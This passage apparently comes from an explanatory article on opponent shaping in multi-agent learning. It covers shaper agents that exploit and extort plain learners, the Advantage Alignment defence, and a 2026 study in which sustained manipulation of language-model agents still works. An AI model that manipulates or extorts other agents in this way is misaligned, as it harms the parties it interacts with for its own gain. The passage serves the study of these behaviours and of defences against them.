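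Two plain agents earned 1.00 each. Against a shaper, the plain agent earned 0.10, below its security level of 1, while the shaper earned 3.96 out of a possible 4. These payoffs mean that the plain agent nearly always cooperated while the shaper defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the other agent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest.

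The plain agent could have earned ten times as much by defecting. It didn't defect, apparently because a policy gradient learner barely changes once it is almost certain of its choice. Training lasted only 200 to 300 epochs, so the plain agent might have recovered with more training.

The shaper's extra information does not explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one plain agent a count of the outcomes within each episode, both agents still earned 1.00. The result also held for plain agents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But they adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, while mostly keeping the plain agent's settings the same. A real exploiter might not get as many attempts to find settings that work.

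Shaping helped both agents in the stag hunt. Two plain agents usually ended up hunting alone and averaged 1.30, but a shaper led its partner to hunt together with it, and both earned 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner under its original payoff, and produced mutual cooperation only after the researchers raised its own reward for that outcome from 3 to 6.

### Defences against being shaped

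Freezing an agent's weights stops others from influencing its updates, but this is enough only if the agent already knows how to respond to exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that a much larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, was too cooperative when it used little reasoning, and that greedy agents could exploit it. Ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy in all three games tested, so it was not a good alternative.

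Piche and colleagues instead used *Advantage Alignment*, a shaping method that works without LOLA's costly second derivatives. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. The method replaces the agent's own advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose defecting has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −2 for its partner, and βγ = 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, so it learns to defect less. If they add up to −1, the result is 1 + 2 = 3, so it learns to defect more. The agent thus learns to help partners when things have been going well for it and to hurt them when they have not.

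The method needs the partner's advantages during training but not during play. Piche and colleagues report that a plain learner could not exploit the finished, frozen agent by training against it, and that the agent guided such learners towards cooperation. A shaper would be a harder test than a plain learner.

Training against manipulation does not always work so well. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) placed language-model agents in repeated social interactions with adversaries that also adapted. The agents became somewhat better at their tasks and at choosing whom to cooperate with, but the gains were fragile and sustained manipulation still worked. Most failures came from conflicting advice, gradual drift and too much trust, rather than from immediately obeying a bad request.

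A loss limit like M-Qubed's would prevent some of the damage, but it would not stop extortion that leaves the target's payoff above the security level. With a limit of 1,000 units and a loss of 0.9 per round, the plain agent in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment would start defecting after about 1,100 rounds.

Becoming a shaper offers more protection, but how much depends on the other player's abilities. LOLA gains from plain learners, but M-FOS can exploit LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues expect that COALA-PG would extort LOLA too, because it could watch many LOLA agents learn while they could not see its slower updates. The result can be much better when the agents have similar abilities. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together in a group that included plain learners, both earned about 0.85, close to the payoff for full cooperation.
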